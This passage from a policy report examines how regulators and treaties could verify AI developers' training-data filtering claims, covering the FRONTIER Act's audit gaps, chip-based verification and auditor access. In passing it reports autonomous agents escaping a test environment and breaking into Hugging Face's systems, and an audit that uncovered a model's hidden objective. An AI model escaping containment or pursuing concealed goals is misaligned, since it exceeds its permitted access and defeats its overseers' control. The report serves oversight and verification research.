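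But an auditor might have nothing to test, because the bill's reporting, audit and record-keeping sections do not require developers to save checkpoints or record the data order. Developers would have to keep the assessment reports and supporting materials for at least five years. A checkpoint might count as supporting material if an assessor had used it, but the developer could have deleted it long before the assessment. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that the bill starts oversight too late because it lacks truly independent verification and records made at the time.

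The bill's sponsor introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House sent it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). OpenAI has endorsed the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

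A separate Senate bill, from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers above a computing threshold submit models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Such tests can't show which documents a model was trained on.

### Proposals for treaties

Governments that distrust each other would need stronger evidence than companies now give regulators. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by researchers at RAND, the University of Bristol and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, proposes six largely independent ways to get that evidence. Three are technical: security features in AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews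 with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

The proposal covers work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. It would therefore cover a rule about 90% of a leading model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all the data, because a developer could break that rule with little computation. Filtering claims usually concern all the data, and the few hundred hazardous documents in the earlier examples would be well below what this approach aims to detect.

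The researchers expect power sensors to miss small-scale uses of a model, because these fall within the margin of error. They also doubt that whistleblowers and interviews would reliably reveal such uses, since few people need to take part. Chip features and network devices might do better because they can inspect the code and data directly. The same reasoning probably applies to a small amount of hidden training. But chip features and network devices need substantial research, while whistleblower programs could start soon.

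*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a secure processor attached to each AI chip that could save snapshots of the chip's memory. These snapshots could solve a problem with ordinary checkpoints, which is that the developer chooses when to save them and could fabricate them. The review estimates that engineers could design and test one version of the processor in under two years and fit it to existing chips. It expects most of the other mechanisms to need years of research and calls a data center that both sides trust "a tall order", though physical inspections could often substitute for missing technology.

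### The dispute over access

Developers have good reasons to restrict access to a training record. The last checkpoint is the finished model, and anyone who stole it along with the optimizer state could continue training it. Earlier checkpoints add little to that risk, but the training data, its order and the settings reveal much about how the developer built the model. The list of rejected documents is also dangerous because it gathers hazardous texts in one place.

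Publishers could use document hashes to find their books in the training data, just as an auditor could use them to search for excluded documents. A developer facing copyright claims may therefore be reluctant to show even the hashes.

These concerns affect where and how an auditor should work more than whether an audit should happen. An auditor could run memorization tests on the developer's premises and take away only the scores. But a dishonest developer could tamper with tests run on its own machines, so the auditor would need to bring trusted equipment or use secure hardware.

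Too many restrictions can make an audit almost meaningless. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

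Goyal and colleagues also tested how much access auditors need for three tasks. When auditors estimated how differently a model treats two groups, more queries and computation helped them more than seeing inside the model. When they tried to detect a developer that reported a model's response to a different input, access to the model's internal layers was decisive. Goyal and colleagues did not test claims about training data, but they cite an exercise in which auditors with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team limited to ordinary queries did not.

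Small developers may find audits burdensome because they would have to pay for auditors and staff, as well as storage, which is a minor part of the cost. A developer that fine-tunes another company's model also can't supply the earlier part of the training record. The spending thresholds in the *FRONTIER Act* would exempt most small developers from its audits. Open projects like Apertus show that small teams can document their data well, which weakens the case for exempting large companies from disclosure.

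### Training after the last audited checkpoint

A developer could pass an audit and then train the model on hazardous documents before releasing it. Enough fine-tuning to restore filtered knowledge can cost under $100, by the estimate given earlier. Treaty schemes that account for the work of thousands of chips would almost certainly miss such a small amount of training.

To rule this out, the auditor has to match the released model to the last audited checkpoint. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can hash them and compare the result with the checkpoint's hash. Developers often round the weights before release to save memory. This changes the hash, so the auditor would first have to round the checkpoint in the same way.

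Matching a deployed model to a checkpoint is harder when the developer offers the model only through an online service, because users can't see which weights produced an answer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests running the model in a protected part of the chip that can confirm which weights and code are in use, but warns that existing chips may not be secure enough to withstand a determined government.

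Every later update to the model raises the same problem. The *FRONTIER Act* would require a new report after a "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how the developer deploys the model. Its examples include releasing the weights, adding a feature and enabling a new kind of fine-tuning, but not further training by the developer. The bill leaves the detailed criteria to later regulations. To keep a filtering claim verifiable, the developer would have to extend the training record with each update and commit to the new checkpoint before releasing it.
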